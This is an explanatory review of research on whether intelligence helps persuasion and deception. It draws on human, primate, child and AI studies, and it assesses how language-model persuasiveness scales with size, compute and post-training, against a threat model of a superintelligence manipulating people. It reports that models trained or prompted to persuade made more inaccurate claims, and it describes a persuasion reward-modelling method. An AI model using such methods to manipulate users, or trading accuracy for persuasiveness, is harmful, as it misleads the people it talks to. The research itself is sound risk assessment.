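Very few studies compare people's intelligence with their skill at deceiving others. In *"You can't kid a kidder"* (2012), Wright, Berry and Bird had volunteers take turns stating either their real opinion or a false one while the others judged whether they were lying. Good liars were also good at detecting lies, but neither skill was related to intelligence. With only about 50 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest correlation.

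*Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (Turpin and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, links intelligence to the ability to sound convincing. Participants had to explain concepts convincingly, including some that the researchers had made up. Other people tended to find the more intelligent participants' explanations more satisfying. This task is closer than face-to-face lying to what a language model does, since participants wrote their answers and didn't have to control their voice or expression. But the readers had nothing at stake and no reason to be suspicious, so the task was very different from persuading someone to hand over money.

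### Why the measured correlations may be too low

Two statistical problems tend to make correlations like these look smaller than they are. The first, range restriction, arises when the people in a study differ less than people in general do. If a company hires only candidates with good exam results, its staff will have fairly similar IQs, and it will be hard to see what difference IQ makes. The second is measurement error. A salesperson's figures for one year, for example, depend partly on luck, which doesn't correlate with IQ.

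Suppose the correlation between IQ and persuasive skill in the whole population is .30. IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 in the population but only 10 among a company's sales staff. If *r* is the correlation in the population and *u* is the ratio of the two spreads, 10/15, the standard formula gives the correlation among the staff:

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²) = .20 / .975 = .205

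Now suppose that 85% of the variance in the staff's IQ scores reflects real differences in intelligence, and that 50% of the variance in their sales figures reflects real differences in skill. These percentages are the *reliability* of each measure. The correlation that the company observes is then:

.205 × √(.85 × .50) = .13

A correlation of .13 is less than half the true figure of .30, and it is much harder to detect. A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30, and about 460 for the same chance with .13.

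Both problems probably affect the studies of negotiation and lying, where participants are often students and researchers may observe each of them only briefly. Having each person negotiate with several others can reduce measurement error, because the results depend less on luck with a single opponent. *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a study in which nearly 150 business students formed groups of four or five, and each student negotiated with every other member of the group.

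Measurement error is a poor explanation for the .04 correlation between intelligence and sales, though. If sales figures were mostly noise, they couldn't correlate .41 with the drive to achieve. Range restriction doesn't easily explain it either, because a narrow range of intelligence among salespeople should also have reduced the correlation between intelligence and supervisors' ratings, which was .40.

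A different kind of selection might explain the .04. Suppose a company hires anyone who is either very clever or very charming. Employees who aren't very clever must have been hired for their charm, so they will be more charming on average than the clever ones, even if the two qualities are unrelated among applicants. If charm helps people sell, this could hide a real benefit of intelligence. The safest reading of the .04 is that, among people already hired to sell, the more intelligent sell hardly any more than the rest.

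Range restriction and measurement error matter less for manipulative disposition, because neither will change a true correlation of zero, and in large samples the correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism is very close to zero. The correlation with psychopathy is less certain. When Michels pooled the original data from seven studies (966 people), the correlation with intelligence was −.32, although most of the individual studies showed about −.1. Range restriction within each study may explain the difference, or the studies may have recruited different kinds of people. If one group has a lower average IQ and a higher average psychopathy score than another, combining them produces a negative correlation even if there is none within either group.

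Ratings can also be biased upwards. A supervisor who knows that an employee is clever may credit him with other strengths, which would inflate the .40 correlation in sales and some of the correlations with leadership.

### Simonton's model of the too-intelligent leader

A correlation describes a straight line, so it can mislead if influence rises with intelligence up to a point and then falls. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a series of models in 1985 in which this happens. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the models and reports a test of them.

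Simonton starts by assuming that people follow whoever is best at solving problems. A leader's influence then depends on the share of the group who are less intelligent than she is. In a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, a leader with an IQ of 100 is more intelligent than 50% of the members, one with 116 than 84%, and one with 132 than 98%. Above the average, each 16-point gain adds less influence than the one before, but more intelligence never reduces influence.

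He then adds that people must understand a leader to follow her, and assumes that they can't if her IQ is more than about 16 points above theirs. Her potential followers are then only the people whose IQs fall between hers and 16 points below it. Their share is largest, at 38%, when her IQ is 108.

She also has rivals. Everyone in the group who is more intelligent than she is can find fault with her proposals, so Simonton subtracts their share from the share of potential followers. If *z* is the leader's distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below that point, her influence is:

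[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent than the leader but can still understand her, and the second is the share who are more intelligent. The expression is largest when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is an IQ of 119 in this group.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent members who understand her | More intelligent members | Difference |
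|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 points |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 points |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

In the most general version, a leader's ideal IQ depends on the group. If the group's average IQ is 110, the ideal leader has an IQ of about 129. The ideal gap is wider in groups that care mostly about a task and narrower in groups that care mostly about getting along.

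This is a human version of the gap-dependent curve that eventually falls, and if it held for every kind of influence, a superintelligence would be very bad at persuading us. But it assumes that intelligent leaders don't simplify what they say. Simonton argues that less intelligent group members would find simple language condescending and more intelligent ones would find it unsophisticated. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if a leader could simplify her message and everyone still accepted it, comprehension would stop mattering and more intelligence would always help. Simplifying without putting anyone off is hard for a manager who addresses thirty people at once, but a con artist who talks to one person at a time can choose whatever words suit that person.

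The model also leaves out trust. Patients take the pills a doctor prescribes without following her reasoning, because they believe she is competent. The politician in the earlier example who relies on an AI adviser with a good record is in much the same position as these patients. Yet the model, taken literally, implies that a doctor with an IQ of 148 could influence almost nobody in an average town.

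To test the model, Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. They had scores for 171 of the managers on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test, and these managers had an average IQ of about 111. The companies' personnel departments chose about a dozen subordinates, colleagues and superiors of each manager to describe the manager's behaviour anonymously, and on average about eight replied. Because the researchers estimated that the subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, they predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of about 124.

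The analysis used a curve that could bend downwards, and adjusted for differences in personality, age, sex, company, country and year. Ratings rose with intelligence and then fell on eight of ten measures of good leadership, such as inspiring people or setting a strategy. The average peak was at an IQ of about 120, which is statistically compatible with the prediction. The results did not support the matching prediction for bad leadership, that managers of very low or very high intelligence would look worst.

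The evidence that ratings rise with intelligence is better than the evidence that they then fall. The managers' scores were roughly normally distributed, so only about 38 of the 171 should have scored above the peak, and only about 10 above the point at which the researchers report a clear decline. The fitted curve was a parabola, which falls after its peak as steeply as it rose, so it may show a decline even if ratings actually level off. Another reason for caution is that Simonton helped to test his own theory.

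The study's main results concern which behaviours people noticed in the managers, not what the managers achieved, although Fradera (2017), in a summary for the British Psychological Society, took the study as evidence that too much intelligence can harm a leader's effectiveness. How leaders appear to others can differ from how well they perform. Antonakis and colleagues mention research by Simonton in which the more brilliant American presidents performed better in office but won their elections by narrower margins. The election result may be more relevant to manipulation, since winning votes is a matter of persuasion and governing well is largely not.

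### The target's intelligence

Intelligence may also affect how easy someone is to influence. In 1968 the social psychologist William McGuire pointed out that a message changes someone's mind only if the person takes it in, which he called reception, and then accepts it, which he called yielding. The chance of success is roughly the chance of reception multiplied by the chance of yielding. More intelligent people are better at following an argument, which makes reception more likely, but they are also better at finding its flaws, which makes yielding less likely.

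| Target's intelligence (invented figures) | Chance of reception | Chance of yielding | Chance of changing their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 90% | 30% | 27% |

With these figures, people of medium intelligence are the easiest to persuade, but this depends on how difficult the message is. If a slogan is so simple that everyone takes it in, only yielding matters, and the least intelligent people are the easiest to persuade. If the argument is long and technical, it may not persuade the least intelligent people because they don't follow it.

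Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested these ideas in a 1992 meta-analysis, *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*. They found McGuire's hump for self-esteem, with people of moderate self-esteem the easiest to influence. For intelligence they found no hump, and less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent ones. That fits one prediction of the gap-dependent curve, that the same persuader will have more effect on people who are less able to resist. It doesn't show that the persuader's intelligence matters, because the meta-analysis compared audiences of different intelligence, not persuaders.

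The result may also understate what a persuader can do in conversation. When everyone receives the same fixed message, some people don't change their minds because they don't understand it. A persuader who can answer questions will notice the confusion and explain the point again in simpler words. Once the target understands the message, only unwillingness to yield keeps them from being persuaded.

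## Evidence from other species and from children

Adults differ from one another in intelligence much less than lemurs differ from chimpanzees, or two-year-olds from twelve-year-olds. If the narrow range among adults hides a link between intelligence and manipulation, comparing species or age groups should make it easier to see. These comparisons are harder to interpret, though, because species and age groups also differ in many other ways.

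### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

Until the 1980s most scientists assumed that intelligence evolved to solve physical problems, such as finding food and remembering safe places. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, recounts how a few researchers came to think the harder problems were social. In 1966 Alison Jolly noticed that lemurs were highly social but seemed inept with objects. Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who knew that captive monkeys handled experimenters' gadgets well, could find nothing nearly as challenging in the wild. He proposed that general intelligence evolved because animals had to live with each other. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected this work in a 1988 book and called the idea the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

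A monkey's rivals for food and mates may also be its allies, so it helps the monkey to know who is related to whom and who is likely to retaliate. In one of Byrne's examples, a young monkey sees an adult monopolising good food and screams. His mother, who outranks the adult, rushes over and drives it away, leaving the food to her son.

Byrne warns against confusing the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis with Machiavellianism, the personality trait. The hypothesis covers any social skill that ultimately benefits the animal or its relatives, including grooming a useful friend and making up after a fight.

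The hypothesis is also about where intelligence came from, which is a slightly different question from whether it helps with manipulation. If primates became intelligent by outwitting each other, we would expect intelligent primates to be good at manipulation, but we couldn't expect the same of a mind that became intelligent another way, such as by training on computer code. Researchers have disagreed about whether social competition produced general intelligence or a separate social ability. If the ability is separate, a species could be good at manipulation and poor at other things.

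### Deception and the primate brain

Byrne and Whiten asked primatologists for every case they knew of "tactical deception", in which an animal uses ordinary behaviour in a way likely to mislead another, to the deceiver's advantage. One chimpanzee, described in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, heard an aggressive rival approaching from behind and rearranged his lips to get rid of his fearful grin before turning round. In an early analysis of the catalogue, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, baboons and especially chimpanzees had disproportionately many records, while lemurs and their close relatives had none.

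Byrne and Nadia Corp then compared the records with measurements of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is heavily involved in learning and planning. Their paper, *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), covered 18 species from all the major branches of the primates, according to Zimmer (2004), in *Machiavellian Monkeys*. Scientists watch some species far more than others, which makes raw counts misleading, so Byrne and Corp controlled for observers' effort. They found that the volume of the neocortex predicted the rate of deception well, while neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. The result for group size suggests that large-brained primates don't deceive more just because they have more companions to deceive.

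However, a species could have a high rate of deception without being good at it, because its members try often and fail often. The most skilful deceptions may go unrecorded because they fool the scientist too. Observers may also be quicker to suspect a trick when a chimpanzee wanders away from food than when a lemur does, which would produce a correlation between recorded deception and brain size even if the two species behaved identically.

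*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) proposes that deception depends on how much an animal can gain from it. In the paper's model, animals help partners who seem to help in return. Suppose an animal gains 1.5 units when it receives help and loses 0.5 when it gives help, so that two cooperators each gain 1 unit per round. An animal that never helps, but hides this well enough to receive help in 84% of rounds, gains 1.26 units per round on average, minus whatever it loses by deceiving. It does better than a cooperator if that loss is less than 0.26 units. If partners detect the deception more often and help in only 60% of rounds, the deceiver gains at most 0.9 units and would do better to cooperate.

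Species that cooperate in more ways should therefore deceive more. To test this, McNally and Jackson scored 24 primate species, giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They estimated the effects on deception of this score and of the neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain), controlling for the amount of research on each species.

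| Predictor of deception | Coefficient, wild animals only | Coefficient, captive animals included |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation score | 0.96 (*p* = .010) | 0.72 (*p* = .005) |
| Neocortex ratio | 0.83 (*p* = .20) | −0.04 (*p* = .93) |

Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of one plus the deception rate when the predictor rises by one unit. Cooperation predicts deception in both data sets, but the neocortex doesn't predict it in either. This is weak evidence that the neocortex makes no difference, because its coefficient for wild animals has a standard error of 0.63, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 2.1. McNally and Jackson also caution that the records are almost all anecdotes, and describe their comparison as initial support for their idea, not an authoritative test.

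A broader study supports the link with intelligence. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, recorded which of 11 behaviours researchers had observed in 68 genera (groups of closely related species). Deception tended to occur in the same genera as tool use, innovation, social learning and coalitions. An index of these behaviours rose with brain size, neocortex size and scores on laboratory tests of intelligence, although the test scores accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the index. This suggests that primates have a fairly general intelligence that they use for deception among other things. But Shultz and Dunbar recorded only whether each behaviour occurred, so one known deception counted the same as fifty.

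### Doubts about brain size

Brain size is a rough substitute for intelligence, and results depend on how researchers measure brain size. Shultz and Dunbar also reviewed 44 earlier studies of primate brains. Neocortex size was related to cognition and behaviour in all eight analyses that tested it, but brain size relative to body size was in only three of nine. They defend the absolute measures, arguing that a larger brain can process more information whatever the size of the body. They acknowledge that researchers may not have reported some negative results and that many of the studies reused the same brains.

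The results also depend on statistical choices. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, tried every combination of six possible explanations for brain size in 40 primate species, always controlling for body weight. The number of females in a group significantly predicted neocortex size in all 32 models that included it, but total brain size in only 4 of 32. The rate at which a species invents new behaviour, which should be a sign of intelligence, was never significant. Wartel and colleagues conclude that the data don't justify singling out any one of the six explanations.

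*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), a larger analysis of 128 species, found larger brains in species with more complex social lives and smaller brains in those that live mainly on leaves. Social life seems less important outside the primates. *Why big brains?* reports that brain size follows ecology in carnivores, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports the same for octopuses and their relatives.

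These studies are stronger evidence against the evolutionary explanation than against the correlation between brain size and deception. Animals might have evolved large brains to find fruit and then used them to trick each other. Byrne himself no longer thinks that social competition can explain all the differences in intelligence between animals. Great apes don't live in larger groups than many monkeys do, and their technical skill, for example with tools, is what sets them apart.

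Byrne also thinks that most tactical deception requires only good memory and fast learning. The young monkey may once have screamed in real distress, found himself alone with the food afterwards, and tried screaming again. He could have done this without knowing what his mother believed. If so, the primate data may be better evidence of how quickly animals learn what works than of how well they understand each other.

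### Children's lies

Children provide a comparison within one species. Psychologists relate children's lying to two abilities. *Theory of mind* is the understanding that other people's beliefs, desires and knowledge may differ from one's own. *Executive function* is a set of skills for controlling one's thinking, such as suppressing an impulse, holding something in mind and switching between tasks.

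In a common experiment, a researcher hides a toy, tells a child not to look at it and leaves the room. Many children look, then deny it when the researcher returns and asks, which takes only one word. The researcher then asks what the child thinks the toy is. A child who promptly names the toy reveals that he looked, so to keep up the lie he has to pretend not to know or make a plausible wrong guess. Keeping up the lie is a better test of skill than the first denial, which depends partly on disposition, since a child who admits to looking may simply be honest.

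*Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* reports that a meta-analysis of 47 papers, with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19, found a correlation of .13 between lying and executive function. The correlation is small, given how much children change over those years. Executive function seems more likely to help children keep up a lie than start one, because they have to suppress the true answer and remember what they are supposed not to know, but a correlation with lying in general doesn't distinguish between the two. Age could also hide a link between executive function and skill at lying, if older children lie better but have learned to do it less.

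The evidence linking theory of mind to lying depends on which part of theory of mind researchers test. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Children who better understood that people want different things, and that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it, later developed further as liars. So did children who were better at suppressing impulses. Understanding that someone can hold a false belief did not predict later lying, which is surprising because a lie is meant to create a false belief.

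*Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did find a link between false-belief understanding and lying. In the study, 109 children aged 3 to 5 played a version of hide-and-seek in which they could lie to benefit someone else, and those who understood false beliefs lied more. The two studies' results may differ because lying for someone else is a different task, or because Zhang and colleagues tested each ability only once instead of following the children over time.

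Zhao and colleagues also found an influence in the opposite direction, since children's lying predicted how well they later understood the connection between beliefs and emotions. Children may learn about other minds by lying and watching what happens. If practice at lying improves the abilities that make lying easier, a simple correlation will overstate how much those abilities contribute to lying.

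### Manipulation without much intelligence

The primate and child studies concern deception that animals and children work out for themselves. Other kinds of deception require much less intelligence. *Catch me if you can*, a study of how wild mice dodge capture, describes the psychologist Robert Mitchell's four-level classification of deception. At the lowest level, an organism deceives because of how it is built. The beetle daisy, for instance, has spots that look like female bee flies, and males that try to mate with the spots pollinate the flower. At the second level, an animal deceives through a fixed response to a trigger, and at the third, through behaviour it learned because it was rewarded. An animal intends to deceive only at the fourth level.

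Cuckoos manipulate other birds mostly through the two lowest levels. A female common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the egg often resembles the host's own. Soon after hatching, the chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest, then begs so insistently that the warblers keep feeding it even when it is several times their size. It has never seen another cuckoo do either of these things. Over many generations, cuckoos whose eggs and calls fooled their hosts left more descendants, so natural selection produced tricks that a human con artist would have to think up.

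Some cats seem to have learned to influence people. When they want food, they add a high-pitched, cry-like sound to their usual low purr. Karen McComb and colleagues studied this "solicitation purr" in 2009, using recordings that ten owners made of their own cats, according to Discover's *Your Cat Controls You With an Un-Ignorable Purr*. Listeners found these purrs more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones, even if they had never owned a cat. When the researchers removed only the high-pitched part, the purr sounded much less urgent. McComb suggests in Scientific American's *Manipulative meow* that cats may learn to purr this way because owners tolerate it, whereas meowing is likely to get a cat thrown out of the bedroom.

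The cat doesn't need to know why the sound works, only to repeat whatever gets it fed. So the cat in Ceglowski's example may well be able to get Hawking out of bed, even though Hawking can't get it into a carrier. An AI product could similarly come to influence its users without any evident intent.

The purr may be an effective request rather than manipulation, since the cat really is hungry. Either way, cuckoos and cats show that effective influence doesn't require general intelligence, though intelligence may still help. Each animal has only one trick, which works on one kind of target, and a cuckoo can't think of another if its hosts learn to recognise its eggs. A more intelligent manipulator might work out within hours a trick that took cuckoos thousands of generations to evolve, and could change its method when the target caught on.

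### Deceiving a less intelligent species

The primate data and the studies of children suggest that more cognitively able individuals or species deceive their own kind somewhat more often. In both cases the deceiver and the target have similar minds. A chimpanzee can learn what other chimpanzees notice by living among them for years, and its eyes, appetites and fears are much like theirs. The threat model involves a superintelligence and a human, who are a very different pair.

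Human hunting is probably the closest natural example. Hunters float wooden decoys on ponds to lure ducks, and imitate deer calls to draw deer within range. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, note that deception is generally rarer in nature than honest communication, because selection favours animals that aren't easily fooled by their own kind. Ducks have had much less opportunity to evolve a defence against decoys.

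Duck hunters' use of decoys is some evidence that a much more intelligent species can deceive a less intelligent one without sharing its way of thinking. But hunters also rely on methods that earlier generations worked out by trial and error. A decoy only has to exploit ducks' desire to land near other ducks, and ducks can't warn each other about decoys. Nobody has compared more and less intelligent hunters using the same decoys, so we don't know how much of their success comes from intelligence.

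## Experiments comparing AI models of different size and capability

Researchers can give language models of very different ability the same persuasion task and compare the results. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether better models are more persuasive, although most of them compare models by size, which isn't the same as general capability.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its training compute is the number of calculations used to train it, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Models trained with more compute usually do better on benchmarks, but post-training can also raise a model's scores without making it bigger.

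### Written messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. They gave the openly available models the same post-training so that differences between them would come mainly from size. They also included two of the best commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Then 25,982 Americans each gave their opinion on one issue, some after reading a message by a model or a person and others after reading nothing.

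A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew logarithmically, by about 0.9 points each time the number of parameters doubled.

Even this curve may overstate how persuasive the largest models are. The companies don't disclose the sizes of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. On the fitted curve, a model of that size is 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters, but neither model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which is the smaller size. However, each model wrote only about 30 messages, so the estimates for individual models are rough. More flexible curves also didn't fit the data significantly better.

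Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mostly because they failed at the task less often. The researchers scored the messages on length, readability, emotional and moral language, and "task completion", meaning whether a message was coherent, kept to the topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, and once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer made a significant difference. A threshold curve with a low threshold would produce the same pattern.

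Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores for task completion, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected little gain in persuasiveness from making models bigger. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only single messages, in which a model cannot answer objections.

### Conversations

A year later, many of the same researchers tested conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for the larger GPT-4.5.

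The persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. For example, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters took about 51 times as much compute to train as the version with 8 billion. The base-10 logarithm of 51 is 1.7, so the slope predicts that the larger model will be 1.7 × 1.59 = 2.7 points more persuasive. To gain another 2.7 points from scale alone, Meta would have to multiply the compute by 51 again.

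Among models that the researchers had post-trained identically, the slope was slightly steeper, at 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), an interval that includes both zero and 1.83. In the last experiment, the results of the four leading commercial models did not follow the order of their compute at all.

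| Model | Estimated training compute (10²⁵ operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 21 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 46 | 9.05 |

If compute alone determined the ranking, Grok 3 would come first and the two versions of GPT-4o would tie. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and the compute figures are outsiders' estimates because the companies don't disclose the real ones.

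The scaling studies relate persuasive effect to parameters or compute, but benchmark scores would be more useful here. This matters most for the two versions of GPT-4o. They have the same compute, but the later version may well have been more capable, since companies update models partly to improve general performance.

### Post-training, prompting and personalisation

In a direct comparison, the newer version of GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.50 points. Based on the slope above, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 160). The estimate ranges from 44 to 1,900 times across the slope's interval.

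*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, has the heading "Post-training matters more than model scale". The data support that heading, but they don't show that post-training matters more than general capability. If OpenAI's update made GPT-4o better at reasoning or recalling facts, part of the 3.50 points comes from greater capability.

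The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method, persuasion reward modelling, worked in three steps:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They used these to train a second copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind.
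3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would work best.

This method raised the persuasive effect of the open Llama models by 2.32 points on average. The 8-billion-parameter Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method therefore seems to make strong persuasion available to people who can't afford a large model. But the small Llama chose its replies with the help of a reward model built from GPT-4o, so the system as a whole was not small.

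Commercial models gained much less from the same method, an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model little variation to select from.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.19 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
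| Persuasion reward modelling, open models | 2.32 |
| Persuasion reward modelling, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% in relative terms, and prompting by up to 27%. The best of eight prompts told the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two techniques well regarded by political campaigners: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

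Personalisation helped very little, although many people worry about it. The researchers gave the models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, education, party and other details. No version increased persuasion by more than 1 point. A model may not need such details in advance when it can ask the person, or respond to what they have just written.

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. These results fit the earlier suggestion that a model might persuade mainly by knowing more than its listener.

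The evidence on which kind of persuasion training works is less consistent. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this did not make the models significantly more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse in a trial with 835 participants. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on which of two arguments had worked better added nothing.

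That trial is hard to compare with the larger one for several reasons. Participants read texts instead of having conversations. The starting model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so it may have been easy to improve. GPT-4 also did no better than a neutral text, which is surprising given its results elsewhere.

Dalmiere and colleagues trained the model on conspiracy websites because it kept refusing to make texts more persuasive, even after other developers had modified it to refuse less. A model that refuses will look unpersuasive in an experiment even if it is skilled at persuasion.

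*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey later extended to cover research up to October 2025, describes several smaller comparisons in which the larger or newer model persuaded better. It also describes an exception, in which researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to maximise engagement, and it beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o at writing content that spread through a social network. Content can spread without persuading, since people often share things that make them angry, but the result fits the view that a small model can beat a large one at a narrow task.

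### Persuasion and accuracy

About 81% of the models' claims in the *Levers* experiments were accurate, according to automated fact-checking that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Reward modelling reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in the Llama models. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

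Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether more persuasive models succeed by deceiving people, as this pattern might suggest, and found little support for the idea. When they told the largest Llama to make up information, it made slightly more false claims than when they told it to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. AISI suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product of trying to produce as many claims as possible, because the model eventually runs out of reliable ones.

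Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the effect of size alone is reassuring on the question of manipulation. But models became less accurate when prompted or trained to be more persuasive. Accuracy also varied widely among commercial models. GPT-4.5 made more false claims than GPT-3.5, a much weaker model that OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

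In the conditions the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate. A listener who believes a false statistic has been misled, even if it wasn't what changed her mind.

### Newer models from four developers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, run in August 2025, some participants talked with a model that argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a 43-second video of a human advocate arguing for the same policy.

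Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of participants who supported the policy by 22.4 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it by 20.9 points, GPT-4.1 by 19.0, Grok 4 by 18.8 and the video by 13.5. These figures are not comparable with those in the *Levers* study, which measured average movement on a 100-point scale.

All four models beat the video, but the comparison favored them. In a typical conversation, the model wrote about 600 words over seven turns and could reply to whatever the participant said. The advocate in the video had less than a minute and couldn't respond to objections.

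The second experiment, in November 2025, had no human persuader. The models argued about the same tuition policy or a $15 minimum wage, and always took the side the participant had opposed at the start. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the information prompt from the *Levers* study.

| Model | Overall effect (points) | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Median words per conversation |
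|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 769 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 1,096 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 562 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 579 |

The information prompt, the most effective one in the *Levers* study, nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Chen and colleagues had another model rate the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no correlation with how far people moved. Suggesting concrete actions, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive correlation, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. These results conflict with the idea that claim density drives persuasion. But they are only correlations, and a model may be more likely to suggest signing a petition once the listener has started to agree.

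### Does capability explain the differences?

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness. They base this mainly on a comparison with an earlier experiment in a similar setting, in which some of the same researchers found no significant difference between an older model, Claude 3.5, and human campaign advertisements. The newer models clearly did better than advertisements.

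The ranking of the models doesn't fit this conclusion well. Chen and colleagues cite Grok 4's score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, which was about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. Yet Grok 4 came last or next to last on both issues in August and last overall in November. It was less persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line.

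The ranking also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Its two results differed by 9.4 points, more than the overall gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. A test with a single prompt could therefore have ranked GPT-5 first or last, even though its capability was the same in both cases.

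Response length doesn't explain the ranking either. In August, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 wrote almost the same amount, 644 and 648 words in a typical conversation, but Claude was ahead on both issues. In November, GPT-5 wrote the most but finished behind Claude. It seems more likely that developers post-train their models differently, which gives the models different habits in conversation.

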